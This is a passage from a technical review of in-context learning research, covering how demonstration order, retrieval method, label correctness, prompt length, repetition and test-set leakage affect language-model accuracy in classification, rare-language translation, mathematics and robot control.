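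Xiang and colleagues instead fine-tuned models to represent a demonstration similarly wherever it appears, which reduced order sensitivity on five benchmarks. This is useful only when order is irrelevant to the task. In another of Chlon and colleagues' tests, the first demonstration had a special meaning, and restarting the position numbers raised the loss from 0.124 to 0.660. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) notes that even an ideal learner should consider order if the task changes partway through the prompt or if earlier answers determined which examples came next.

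## Choosing different demonstrations

Swapping some demonstrations for others while keeping their number fixed can test whether their content matters. A demonstration may be called relevant because its input resembles the target item, because it comes from the same source or subject area, or because its answer is correct. These properties don't always go together. For the target message "I tried to add 50 pounds but it wouldn't go through", a message about a declined card payment has similar wording but a different topic. One about a lost card comes from the same bank and may have the correct label, but it has little else in common with the target. One about a refused top-up is a close match, but labelling it "card lost" would mislead the model.

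### Retrieval by shared words or by meaning

The simplest retrieval methods count words. BM25, a formula from search engines, raises a candidate's score for every word it shares with the target item, and rare words count for more:

score = Σ IDF(w) · f(w) · (k₁ + 1) / (f(w) + k₁ · (1 − b + b · L/L̄))

IDF(w) = ln(1 + (N − N_w + 0.5) / (N_w + 0.5))

The sum is over the words w of the target item. Here f(w) is the number of times w appears in the candidate, L is the candidate's length, and L̄ is the average length of all N candidates, of which N_w contain w. The constants k₁ and b, often set to 1.5 and 0.75, limit the credit a candidate gets for repeating a word or for being long.

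Suppose "go" occurs in 100 of 1,000 stored bank messages and "through" in 50. The message "My card payment did not go through" shares both words with the target. If its length is average, it scores 2.3 for "go" and 3.0 for "through", a total of 5.3. "My top-up was refused twice this morning" has the right topic but scores zero because it shares no words with the target.

Embedding retrieval can avoid this mistake. A separate network, the encoder, turns each text into a list of several hundred numbers, its embedding, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. A common measure of similarity between two embeddings a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

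similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

In *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) used embeddings to choose demonstrations. Their method, KATE, encodes the available examples and the target item, finds the k examples nearest to the target, and puts them in the prompt with their answers. They compared several existing encoders and found them good enough to retrieve sentences with similar meanings.

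*Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) lists this study among several in which retrieval improved classification, but notes that what the model learns from the retrieved examples is less clear. If most of a message's nearest neighbours have the label "failed top-up", a program can pick that label by majority vote without a language model. The paper therefore compares the model with a vote among the same neighbours to measure how much the model contributes.

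### Whether the answers have to be correct

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) found that random labels in the demonstrations worked about as well as correct ones. Many researchers took this to mean that models use demonstrations mainly to learn the format of the task. The inputs still mattered. When Min and colleagues used the target item as the input in every demonstration and gave each copy a random label, the model did significantly worse than with most other kinds of demonstrations.

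Random labels are a weak test of whether a model learns from labels. On a task with two labels, about half of them are correct by chance. Suppose a learner expects 90% of labels to be right if they have their normal meanings and 10% if someone has reversed them. Each correct label then multiplies the odds of normal meanings by 9, and each wrong one divides them by 9. Two correct and two wrong labels cancel out, so a learner that already knows what "positive" means doesn't change its mind. Four reversed labels would divide the odds by 6,561. An ideal learner could therefore be unaffected by random labels on a familiar task and still learn from reversed ones.

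Later results mostly fit this account. *Linear-Time Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning via Gradient Estimation* (2025) repeated the random-label result with a model of 7 billion weights. On two familiar sentiment tasks, SST-2 and CR, the model's accuracy was about 89.5% and 74.2% respectively, whether the labels were correct, random or the model's own guesses. But when Agarwal and colleagues rotated the labels of financial news, Gemini learned the new meanings, given enough demonstrations.

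Smaller models may be less able to do this. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), which compares correct labels with reversed ones, argues that small models can't flip the meanings of their labels. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found otherwise on tasks such as detecting hate speech. Two of its models, with 1.2 and 1.3 billion weights, gained little from correct labels and did much worse when all the labels were wrong. When the experimenters also reversed the labels in the answer key, both models gained from the demonstrations, as did every other model in the study. The scoring explains part of the disagreement, because a model that follows reversed labels scores worse against the original answer key and better against the reversed one.

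Labels also affect a model in ways that have little to do with whether they are correct. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) gave all the demonstrations the same label, and accuracy fell to 12% or less in models with 0.8 to 8 billion weights. When the labels were a mixture of nonsense words such as "foo" and "vex", the model gave those words 42% to 67% of the probability and the correct answer, "dog", less than 0.2%. Predicting another nonsense word after a list of them is reasonable for a program that predicts text, although the paper considers it irrational because varied nonsense labels give no information about the task. The result shows that a model can depend heavily on which labels appear in the prompt but not on which inputs they are paired with.

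When a prompt has only one demonstration, its label can also affect the score. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) tested five models on three datasets that ask whether one sentence follows from another. A demonstration labelled as a case where the sentence does follow gave the best result in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, where chance alone would give six or seven. In *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), which tested models on detecting illicit advertising, demonstrations without labels gave worse results than an empty prompt.

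Correct answers in demonstrations matter most when the model couldn't have produced them itself. In *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models*, Baek, Lee and colleagues (2024) replaced some of the answers in long prompts with answers from other demonstrations. Scores changed little when up to about 25% of the answers were wrong, but fell noticeably beyond that. They fell most on long government reports and on translation into Bemba and Ewe, languages in which the model is too weak to detect a wrong translation.

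### Retrieved and random sentence pairs in ten languages

Translation into rare languages is therefore a good test of retrieval, because the demonstrations contain information the model lacks. In *An Empirical Study of Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Machine Translation*, Lu, Jhajj and colleagues (2026) tested it on ten languages: Anaang, Efik, Ibibio and Oro from Nigeria, Sudanese Arabic, Emakhuwa, Ladin, Mauritian Creole, Tamazight and Quechua. (Yinhan Lu led this study; Yao Lu led the 2021 study of film reviews in 24 orders.) For each of 997 English sentences, they chose up to 1,000 sentence pairs from a pool of 1,012, either at random or by using BM25 to compare the English sentences.

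The table shows Gemini 2.5 Flash's average chrF++ scores over the ten languages. The last column gives the share of the retrieved pairs that a random set of the same size would contain on average.

| Sentence pairs | Random | Retrieved | Expected overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.6 | 33.9 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 34.4 | 36.7 | 0.5% |
| 25 | 36.3 | 39.4 | 2.5% |
| 50 | 37.5 | 40.3 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 38.6 | 40.8 | 9.9% |
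| 250 | 40.2 | 41.2 | 24.7% |
| 500 | 41.1 | 41.5 | 49.4% |
| 1,000 | 41.7 | 41.8 | 98.8% |

Fifty retrieved pairs scored 40.3, about the same as 250 random ones at 40.2. Lu and colleagues also describe 250 retrieved pairs as matching 1,000 random ones, though the retrieved pairs scored half a point lower. Retrieval helped GPT-4.1 even more, which averaged 35.7 with 50 retrieved pairs and 34.8 with 250 random ones.

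The two columns had to converge because the pool held only 1,012 pairs. At 1,000 pairs, each set leaves out 12, so the two share at least 988, and their nearly equal scores are not evidence that relevance stops mattering in long prompts. With a pool of 100,000 pairs, the best 50 would probably be closer matches, and 1,000 random pairs would contain only about 1% of the best 1,000. The ratio of 50 to 250 is also specific to a pool of this size.

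At 1,000 pairs, the random and retrieved sets were nearly identical, yet GPT-4.1 scored 2.6 points higher on Sudanese Arabic with the random set. Most of that gap must come from the order of the pairs, chance or some other difference between the runs, so a difference of two or three points in a single language is weak evidence about retrieval. Averages over ten languages are more reliable.

With Gemini and 50 pairs, retrieval added 7.2 points for Oro, 5.3 for Tamazight and 4.2 for Ladin, but only about half a point for Mauritian Creole and Sudanese Arabic. Gemini translated into those last two fairly well without examples, scoring 55.4 and 43.9. It scored only 13.6 for Oro, so it had much more vocabulary to pick up from the prompt.

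Not all of the gains come from vocabulary. Without examples, Gemini wrote Tamazight in the Latin alphabet. A single random pair made it switch to the Tifinagh script, which raised its score from 2.6 to 27.2. Oro improved more gradually, from 17.7 with one random pair to 42.9 with 1,000. A native speaker of Oro rated translations of one sentence from 0 to 100, giving 0 to those made with one and ten examples and 60 to the one made with 250. Yet the average chrF++ score for Oro rose by seven points between one and ten random pairs. This was only one sentence, but it suggests that early gains in chrF++ can come from text that looks like Oro but is useless as a translation.

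Retrieving translation examples by embedding did no better than retrieving them by shared words. With 25 pairs retrieved by a large embedding model, Gemini scored 49.8 on Ladin and 34.7 on Tamazight, compared with 50.8 and 35.5 with BM25, which matches shared words. Exact word matches may suit translation because a pair that contains a word from the sentence being translated usually shows how to translate that word. A dictionary could supply the same information, but adding one to 25 retrieved pairs for Efik and Anaang helped less than adding 25 more pairs. The available dictionaries were small and imperfect, so a better one might have helped more.

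### Bible verses, sentence length and fine-tuning

People who work on a rare language often have a Bible translation and little else. Lu and colleagues tested how useful it is by retrieving Bible verses for the same English sentences, which come from Wikipedia. Seven of the ten languages have a Bible, but they excluded the Sudanese Arabic one after a native speaker told them it was too close to Standard Arabic. These are Gemini's scores with 250 pairs:

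| Language | No examples | Bible, retrieved | Wikipedia, random | Wikipedia, retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efik | 31.3 | 35.3 | 35.1 | 35.4 |
| Ibibio | 25.0 | 32.6 | 33.6 | 34.2 |
| Mauritian Creole | 55.4 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.5 |
| Oro | 13.6 | 24.6 | 39.3 | 41.8 |
| Quechua | 33.4 | 32.4 | 37.9 | 38.6 |
| Emakhuwa | 26.8 | 30.2 | 34.4 | 35.3 |

For Efik, the source hardly mattered. For Quechua, Bible verses were worse than no examples, and for Oro they brought less than half the gain of Wikipedia sentences. In five of the six languages, random Wikipedia sentences beat retrieved Bible verses. Sentences from a shared source have more in common than subject matter, including spelling conventions, modern vocabulary and the habits of particular translators. The experiment doesn't show which of these the Bible lacked.

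The order of the pairs made little difference. Lu and colleagues sorted random pairs from short to long and from long to short, because a model might learn better from easy examples first. They found no significant effect. With retrieved pairs, it didn't matter whether the most similar one came first or last. These tests used up to 25 pairs in five languages.

They also compared prompting with fine-tuning on Gemma 3 27B, an open model. Fine-tuning it with LoRA on all 1,012 pairs raised its Efik score without examples in the prompt from 19.8 to 27.3. Without fine-tuning, the model scored 27.0 with ten retrieved pairs and 28.4 with 25. Combining the two methods worked slightly better than either alone, even though the retrieved pairs came from the same pool as the training data. With 250 retrieved pairs, the model scored 30.1 with fine-tuning and 29.3 without it. Using a stronger model helped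 more than either method, as Gemini scored 33.5 with five pairs.

### Up to a million tokens of Javanese and Sundanese

The ten-language study ran out of sentence pairs long before Gemini ran out of context window. Salim, Carlin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Many-Shot Translation*, went much further, filling prompts with up to about a million tokens to translate between English and either Javanese or Sundanese. They used two open models with 7 and 8 billion weights, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M and a version of Llama 3.1 called Nemotron UltraLong, and three kinds of text:

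- ordinary web text in Javanese or Sundanese, with no translations
- instructions and answers in those languages, which Google Translate had produced from English
- sentence pairs, which GPT-5 had produced by translating Javanese and Sundanese sentences into English and Indonesian

Strictly, only the pairs are demonstrations of translation. The other two kinds test how much a model can learn from seeing the language. The table shows the largest gain in chrF++ points for English-to-Javanese translation and the amount of text that produced it.

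| Text in the prompt | Qwen gain | Tokens | Nemotron gain | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Javanese web text | 0.2 | 262,000 | 1.6 | 2,000 |
| Javanese instructions | 0.5 | 16,000 | 2.9 | 16,000 |
| English–Javanese pairs | 2.7 | 65,000 | 4.1 | 32,000 |
| Indonesian–Javanese pairs | 2.6 | 131,000 | 3.6 | 65,000 |

Salim and colleagues conclude that instructions were about as good as at least one kind of sentence pair. This is true for translation from Javanese into English, where instructions improved the two models by 3.3 and 3.1 points, compared with 3.9 and 3.0 for English pairs. For translation from English into Javanese, pairs were clearly better for Qwen. A model that already writes good English may only need to understand Javanese better, which text in Javanese can help with. For the same number of tokens, pairs also contain only about half as much Javanese as text written entirely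 in Javanese.

They report that most of the gain came by about 16,000 to 65,000 tokens. Qwen scored highest at 131,000 or 262,000 tokens in 13 of 16 combinations of text and direction, but the extra improvement was small. Each highest score is the best of up to 14 prompt lengths, so luck has inflated it somewhat. Scores then fell as prompts filled between half and all of the context window. In some cases Qwen did no better than with no examples, and its answers became much longer, a sign that it was no longer producing normal translations.

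Baek and colleagues saw a similar decline in larger models. When they ran out of examples, they repeated them to keep lengthening the prompt, and scores generally began to fall once the prompt filled more than a quarter of the context window. The repeated examples added nothing misleading, so the length itself probably caused the decline.

The early plateau in Javanese and the steady gains up to 1,000 pairs in the ten-language study involve similar amounts of text, although the results seem to conflict. At about 85 tokens per pair, as in Agarwal and colleagues' Bemba prompts, 16,000 to 65,000 tokens is only about 190 to 770 pairs. The source of the text may also contribute. The Javanese and Sundanese examples came from a different collection from the test sentences, as did the Bible verses, which brought little further gain beyond 100 pairs in most languages. Gemini and GPT-4.1 are also much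 stronger models, and none of these experiments isolates any one of these differences.

### When careful selection makes little difference

Baek and colleagues tested on a wider range of tasks whether choosing demonstrations carefully improves results in long prompts. They ran Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B on 18 datasets covering translation, summarisation, reasoning and classification. Choosing the demonstrations most similar to the target item was significantly better than random choice in only 5 of the 54 combinations of model and dataset. Choosing a varied set was significantly better in 7, ordering the examples from easy to hard in 3, and using only hard examples in 3. They conclude that the main challenge is now finding enough examples to fill the context window.

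This agrees with the translation results more than it seems to. Baek and colleagues also found that choosing similar demonstrations helped when there were few, and that the advantage shrank as they added more. They kept adding demonstrations until they filled the context window or ran out of examples, and some of their translation, reasoning and classification datasets were too small to fill it. Once a prompt includes every available example, all selection methods give the same set.

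Small advantages would also have been hard to detect. For translation, they ran each condition three times, with a typical standard deviation of about 0.4 points. With so few runs and that much variation, a gap must be about 0.9 points to be significant in a t-test, the usual test for a difference between two averages. Retrieval's average advantage in the ten-language study was 1.1 points with 250 pairs and 0.4 with 500. Retrieval may therefore have a small real benefit even though most of the differences were not significant.

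To fill the context window, Baek and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro write 3,000 new examples for each task, rate them, and keep the better half. Adding these to the real examples raised the model's average score from 55.3 to 57.1 on translation, 65.0 to 69.6 on reasoning and 53.9 to 56.0 on classification. The new examples alone did worse than the real ones alone. Without the rating step, adding new examples helped less or, in translation, not at all. Writing extra examples often raised scores more than choosing carefully among the existing ones.

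### A few retrieved demonstrations and many fixed ones

Retrieval also takes more computation than using a fixed set of demonstrations, which the software can process once and cache for reuse. Caching works because the causal mask stops later text from affecting earlier text.

Golchin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, combine the two approaches. Their prompt starts with a large fixed set of demonstrations, which the software caches, and ends with the 20 most similar to the target item. A prompt of n tokens with nothing cached requires an amount of attention computation proportional to n². With c cached tokens and m new ones, the amount is proportional to

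c · m + m²

because each new token attends to the cached text and to the other new tokens. Suppose that the target item is as long as one demonstration and that both count as one unit. With 200 demonstrations, full retrieval costs 201² = 40,401. The mix has 180 cached units and 21 new ones, so it costs 180 × 21 + 21² = 4,221, or about a tenth, which is the saving Golchin and colleagues report. With 50 demonstrations, the saving is only a little more than half.

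They describe the mix as needing about as much computation as a completely fixed prompt, but by this count a fixed prompt with 200 demonstrations needs only 201 units. The same count applies to the savings in the ten-language study. Fifty retrieved pairs need 51² = 2,601 units for each sentence, whereas 250 fixed pairs in a cache need 251. Retrieval therefore saves computation only when the software can't reuse its earlier work, although a provider's prices for cached text may change the comparison.

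Golchin and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash on four datasets, covering logical inference between sentences, question classification, school mathematics and the use of software tools. Where full retrieval was the best of the other methods, the mix matched and sometimes beat it. On question classification, scores with full retrieval hardly changed beyond 50 demonstrations, while scores with random selection were still improving at 200. On the tool task, retrieval was no better than using no demonstrations, random demonstrations helped, and the mix did better than random ones alone. A few close matches may show the model how to handle the current case, and a broad sample may show it what the other possible answers look like. Retrieval is especially weak on multi-step reasoning, where similarly worded problems can need different methods.

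A second version chooses the fixed set less arbitrarily, by grouping the test questions according to their embeddings and using the demonstrations closest to the centre of each group. This requires the test questions in advance, but not their answers. Neither version was consistently better.

A further experiment on three reasoning tasks had only 100 examples available. The mix of fixed and similar demonstrations then repeats some examples, because it picks the two groups separately. With the best proportions, it still beat a prompt containing each of the 100 examples once by about 3% to 6%. Part of this gain may be luck, because each test had only 150 questions and the researchers tried several proportions. If the gain is real, repeating a demonstration can help when it is relevant to the target item. By contrast, Agarwal and colleagues gained nothing by repeating the same 25 Bemba pairs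 for every sentence.

### Similar and useful demonstrations for a robot

Retrieval relies on the assumption that similar demonstrations are useful ones. *Similar Is Not Useful* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on a model that controls a simulated robot arm in tasks such as putting a wine bottle on a rack or ketchup in a basket. Each task had 20 demonstrations, which were recordings of the arm doing the task. At every step, the model received the four recorded frames that looked most like its current camera image, along with the movements that followed them.

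Li and colleagues measured how useful each demonstration was in four steps:

1. They drew 60 random sets of five demonstrations from the 20.
2. They let the robot attempt the task ten times with each set and recorded its success rate.
3. They used regression to estimate how much each demonstration raised or lowered that rate.
4. They kept the five demonstrations with the highest estimates.

The regression is

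φ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy

where each row of X records which demonstrations a set contained, y holds the success rates, and φ gives one score per demonstration. Both X and y are measured relative to their averages, and λ, set to 1, pulls the scores towards zero to limit the effect of noise. Every set has five demonstrations, so a score reflects how much better a demonstration is than the ones it displaces.

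They then tested each set from starting positions they hadn't used for the scoring. Over 19 tasks and 760 attempts per method, the robot succeeded in 66.4% of attempts with the five most useful demonstrations, 55.7% with the five most similar to the starting scene, 55.5% with a random five and 43.8% with the five least useful. The 10.8-point advantage of useful demonstrations over similar ones was far more than chance would explain. Similar demonstrations were no better than random ones.

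Under every method, the model still retrieved the four most similar frames from whichever five demonstrations it had. The experiment therefore shows that choosing the demonstrations by similarity adds nothing once the model already chooses frames that way. When Li and colleagues mixed demonstrations of two tasks with different-looking scenes, all five of the most similar demonstrations came from the right task every time. When the two tasks shared a scene but had different goals, only about half did. The demonstrations need to come from the right task, because giving the robot demonstrations of the wrong one cut its success rate from 87.9% to 1.7% on the tasks it had trained on.

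The advantage of useful demonstrations over similar ones shrank as the sets grew. On seven of the tasks, it was 12.9 points in sets of three, 11.8 in sets of five and 0.7 in sets of ten. Ten is half of the available recordings, so sets chosen in different ways will overlap heavily, as in the translation study. Over two runs on these tasks, the five most useful demonstrations beat the full set of 20 by 7.0 points.

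The scoring took 600 attempts per task. Trying ten random sets of demonstrations ten times each and keeping the best took 100 attempts and achieved about two-thirds of the gain. A language-model user could do something similar by testing different sets on practice questions with known answers.

The scores for individual demonstrations were unreliable. Each demonstration appeared in about 15 of the 60 sets, and scores from one half of the starting positions correlated at only 0.14 with scores from the other half. Choosing five at a time averages out some of that noise. Li and colleagues also tested only one version of one model, on tasks it could sometimes do. They tried to include three other versions, but none succeeded in more than 4 of 40 attempts, even with recordings of the right task.

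## Putting the target item or a near copy in the prompt

The most relevant demonstration possible is the target item itself, with its answer. Experimenters can put some version of it in the prompt to test which parts of a relevant demonstration a model uses. Suppose the target item is "A shirt costs 40 pounds after a 20% discount. What did it cost before?", and the answer is 50 pounds.

| Added to the prompt | Example | What it tests |
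|---|---|---|
| The target item with its answer | The shirt question, followed by "50 pounds" | Copying |
| A near copy with a worked solution | A coat costs 90 pounds after a 25% discount, so it cost 90 / 0.75 = 120 pounds before | Transferring a method |
| The target question again, without an answer | The shirt question twice | Rereading |
| Only the correct answer, on a different question | A question about the length of a rope, or some other unrelated question, answered "50" | Knowing the options |

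The last case matters mainly in classification, where seeing a label such as "failed top-up" means the model doesn't have to guess it. But if the label comes with another message about a refused top-up, the model can also compare the target with that message. To test the effect of the label alone, an experimenter has to attach it to an unrelated message or list the valid labels without examples.

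A reworded bank message normally has the same label as the original, so a model can classify it correctly by copying that label. But a near copy of a mathematics problem can have a different answer, and a model that copies "120 pounds" gets the shirt question wrong. Mathematics is therefore the better test of whether a model can transfer a method.

### How an induction head copies earlier text

Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, which compute their attention weights separately. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe a kind of head that continues a repeated pattern. If the text so far is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head makes "sat" more likely to come next. It does this with the help of another head in an earlier layer:

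1. The earlier head adds to each position information about the token just before it. The position of "sat" now also records that "cat" came before it.
2. The induction head, working from the second "cat", searches for earlier positions that record "cat" as the preceding token. It finds "sat".
3. It raises the probability of the token at that position, so "sat" becomes a more likely continuation.

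Once the model has written "sat", the same steps produce "on", and eventually the whole sentence. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that this takes more than one layer, because "sat" and the second "cat" share no information until the first head links them. Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by testing them on repeated sequences of random tokens, which the model can't have memorised in training.

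To copy the answer to a target item, an induction head has to match the message as well as the preceding token. In the bank prompt, every answer follows "topic:", so a head that matched only the preceding token would match all the answers equally well. Some induction heads can use more of the preceding text, and some seem to match by meaning.

Olsson and colleagues found one of these heads in a model with 13 billion weights. They gave the model lines such as "June lion: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", in which the number shows whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. The head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines in the right category, compared with 25% if it had spread its attention evenly over four equally common categories. It could match a line containing a month and an animal with another such line that shared no words with it.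 A head like this could find the correct label on a related bank message, so the label-only test needs an unrelated one.

Olsson and colleagues measure in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Removing induction heads from small models greatly reduced this difference, but their evidence for large models was mostly correlational. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) tested the mechanism more directly in Llama 3 8B by blocking only the lookup in step 2. Blocking it in 1% of the induction heads lowered performance about as much as removing those heads completely, so they seem to contribute mostly through this lookup.

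### A near copy with a worked solution

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers*, tested near copies on MATH500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. They rewrote each problem so that the same solution process would still work, and checked the new answers by majority vote. They then removed duplicates, defined as problems with very similar embeddings or the same final answer, which left 318 pairs of an original and its near copy.

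The model did much better with the matching near copy in its prompt than with unrelated examples or none. If the filter worked as described, copying the final answer can't explain the gain, so the model must have used something from the solution.

Zhang and colleagues then lengthened the prompt, either by repeating the near copy or by adding unrelated demonstrations. Both helped at first, but as the prompt kept growing, accuracy fell below its level with no demonstrations. They conclude that length alone can cause the decline, since every repeat was as relevant as the first.

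However, repeating a solved problem both lengthens the prompt and adds more instances of a question very like the target, followed by an answer that is wrong for the target. An induction head would have more chances to copy that answer. Padding with neutral text, or repeating a near copy whose answer is also right for the target, would help to separate this effect from that of length. Repetition isn't always harmful, as Agarwal and colleagues found with their Bemba sentence pairs.

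### Answering the wrong question

In another experiment by Zhang and colleagues, Mistral's open model Ministral 3 8B did badly on MATH500 when given demonstrations. The demonstrations were the model's own successful solutions to practice problems. The retrieved ones came from problems it had solved on only some attempts, and their solutions were about three times as long as those in the random ones. The last column gives the share of answers that wrongly matched a demonstration's answer.

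| Demonstrations | Prompt tokens | Correct | Matched a demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.5% | – |
| 3 random | 3,859 | 68.1% | 15.1% |
| 1 retrieved | 3,807 | 68.5% | 14.9% |
| 3 retrieved | 11,112 | 26.5% | 64.3% |

Zhang and colleagues say accuracy collapsed with three retrieved demonstrations because long prompts impair reasoning and because the model sometimes solves a demonstration's problem instead of the target. The second reason explains most of the collapse. If the answers that match a demonstration's are set aside, Ministral got 26.5 of the remaining 35.7 right, or 74%, compared with 80% for both of the shorter prompts. So when it answered the right question, it was only about six points less accurate with the longest prompt. This estimate is rough because some matches may be coincidences and the model may have solved the wrong problem more often when the target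 was hard.

Length could still be making the model confuse the questions. One retrieved demonstration did no more harm than three random ones of the same total length, which fits that explanation. But going from one retrieved demonstration to three also tripled the number of similar questions that the model could confuse with the target. An experimenter could separate the effect of length from that of the number of similar questions by shortening the three solutions, or by padding a single demonstration to 11,000 tokens with neutral text. Another useful and easy test would be to tell the model more clearly which question to answer.

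The collapse also doesn't seem to be typical. Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model, scored 67.7% without demonstrations, 77.9% with three random ones and 74.1% with three retrieved ones. But these gains may have had little to do with mathematics. Gemma's score without demonstrations rose to about 91% when Zhang and colleagues had another model extract the final answers from its failed responses. Many of its original errors were therefore in formatting the answer, which demonstrations can easily correct.

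### Repeating the question without its answer

Repeating a question adds no information about the answer, so it wouldn't help an ideal learner, but it can help a transformer. The causal mask stops the early words of a question from attending to later ones. When the question is repeated, every word in the second copy can attend to the whole of the first.

*Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) tested seven models with the entire prompt repeated once. When the models answered without reasoning, repetition gave significantly better results in 47 of 70 comparisons and significantly worse results in none. At the 10% significance level used, chance alone would produce only three or four significantly better results and as many significantly worse ones. The gains were larger when a multiple-choice prompt listed the options before the question, as we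 would expect from the causal mask, which prevents the first copy of the options from attending to the question.

The largest gains came on tasks designed to show the effect. One gives the model 50 names and asks for the 25th. Repeating the prompt raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy on this task from 21.3% to 97.3%. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops didn't help, so the extra length alone doesn't explain the gains.

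Repeating the prompt doesn't always help, even without the padding problem. Widjaja, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PARTREP*, found that a full repeat raised Qwen2.5-3B's average score on seven tests from 66.9% to 68.5%, but lowered its MMLU score from 62.5% to 60.3%. Repeating only the 15% of tokens that were hardest to predict gave an average of 68.3% and an MMLU score of 63.2%. A partial repeat also needs less computation. A full repeat doubles the length of the prompt and so roughly quadruples the attention computation needed to read it, which would be a large increase for a prompt with a thousand demonstrations.

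Which part of the prompt is repeated also matters. Shaier (2024), in *Asking Again and Again*, repeated only the question on three question-answering datasets and found no effect. If the prompt contains a long passage, the model doesn't reread it when only the question is repeated, and the passage may be the part that benefits from repetition.

#### Repeats compared with filler

In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) had newer models answer 907 fairly easy competition problems with no written reasoning. Each prompt included ten solved problems as demonstrations. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.2% when the target problem appeared once, 49.2% when it appeared twice and 51.2% when it appeared five times. Further repeats made little difference.

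Greenblatt also replaced the repeats with filler, such as counting from 1 to 300. With filler, Opus 4.5 scored 51.0%, almost the same as with five copies of the problem. The extra tokens probably give the model more positions for intermediate calculations before it answers, since rereading can't explain a gain from filler. Two earlier models, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from filler on common tests, according to *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024).

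On generated arithmetic problems, the two methods gave more varied results:

| Model | Problem once | Problem ten times | Once, then counting to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 68.3% | 31.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 59.8% | 58.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2% | 60.3% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 33.3% | 26.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 16.7% | 17.2% | 18.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.8% | 14.2% | 14.3% |

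For Opus 4.5, nearly all of the benefit could come from the extra token positions. GPT-5.2 gained only from the repeats, and filler made Gemini 3 Pro much worse, so the content of the added text mattered for these two models. The weaker models gained little or nothing from either repeats or filler.

In a longer series of tests, Opus 4.5 scored 60.4% with ten copies of an arithmetic problem and 59.9% with forty. Its accuracy didn't collapse as it did for the model in the paraphrase study. However, the problems were much shorter than worked solutions, and a repeated target question has no wrong answer attached for the model to copy.

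#### When the model can reason first

Repetition helps much less when a model can write out its reasoning. Leviathan and colleagues asked their models to think step by step in 28 comparisons, and repetition helped in five, hurt in one and made no significant difference in the other 22. They suggest that reasoning often starts by restating the question, so the model already reads it twice. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Replay Before You Reply*, also found that the gains from repeating only the text shrank when models could reason.

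But when a model reads an image before the question about it, it can't use the question to encode the image, and reasoning written afterwards can't change that encoding. In *Replay Before You Reply*, repeating both the image and the question raised the average scores of all 12 models tested, by up to 1.7 points, and the gains were about as large with reasoning as without.

### How retrieval can leak answers

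An experimenter who deliberately puts the target item in the prompt can account for it when interpreting the score. The item can also end up there by accident if the pool of demonstrations overlaps with the test set. This is much more likely when demonstrations are retrieved by similarity than when they are chosen at random, because retrieval ranks a copy of the question first.

Suppose that 5% of the test questions also appear, with answers, in a collection of 10,000 possible demonstrations. A random set of ten includes the copy of a particular question only 0.1% of the time. Retrieval finds it almost every time. If the model otherwise gets 60% of questions right, but always succeeds when it can copy, retrieval will score

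0.95 × 60% + 0.05 × 100% = 62%

and random selection will score 60%. Retrieval would appear to be two points better even if similar demonstrations were otherwise useless.

Removing exact copies isn't enough, because a question can appear again with one word changed. Experimenters can also remove anything above a chosen level of similarity, as Zhang and colleagues did when they built their pairs. If the cutoff is too high, some answers stay in the prompt, but lowering it also removes demonstrations that a real user would have.

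Near copies can also lower scores. In the WNLI dataset, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. One item pairs "Bill passed the gameboy to John because his turn was next" with "John's turn was next", which follows. Another pairs the same sentence with "Bill's turn was next", which doesn't. Retrieval would tend to pick one of these items as a demonstration for the other, and a model that copied the demonstration's label would be wrong.

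### Test items the model has already seen

A model may also have met the test items during training, so that the answer is available even when the prompt is clean. Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in In-Context Learning*, investigated whether demonstrations make a model more likely to reproduce such items. (Golchin also led the 2025 study that mixed fixed and retrieved demonstrations.)

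Researchers took 200 items from each of four datasets that GPT-4 had probably seen in training. They gave the model the first part of each item, along with its label, and asked it to write the rest. They counted an item as memorised if the result matched the original exactly or nearly. The demonstrations were other items from the same dataset, split the same way.

Without demonstrations or the dataset's name, GPT-4 reproduced 11% to 16.5% of the items, depending on the dataset. With 200 demonstrations, it reproduced 75% of the items in WNLI, about 53% in DBpedia, about 40% in TREC and 24% in RTE. The task in WNLI and RTE is to decide whether one text follows from another, and TREC is a set of questions sorted by type. Removing the labels made little difference except on WNLI, where GPT-4 sometimes completed the other item that began with the same sentence.

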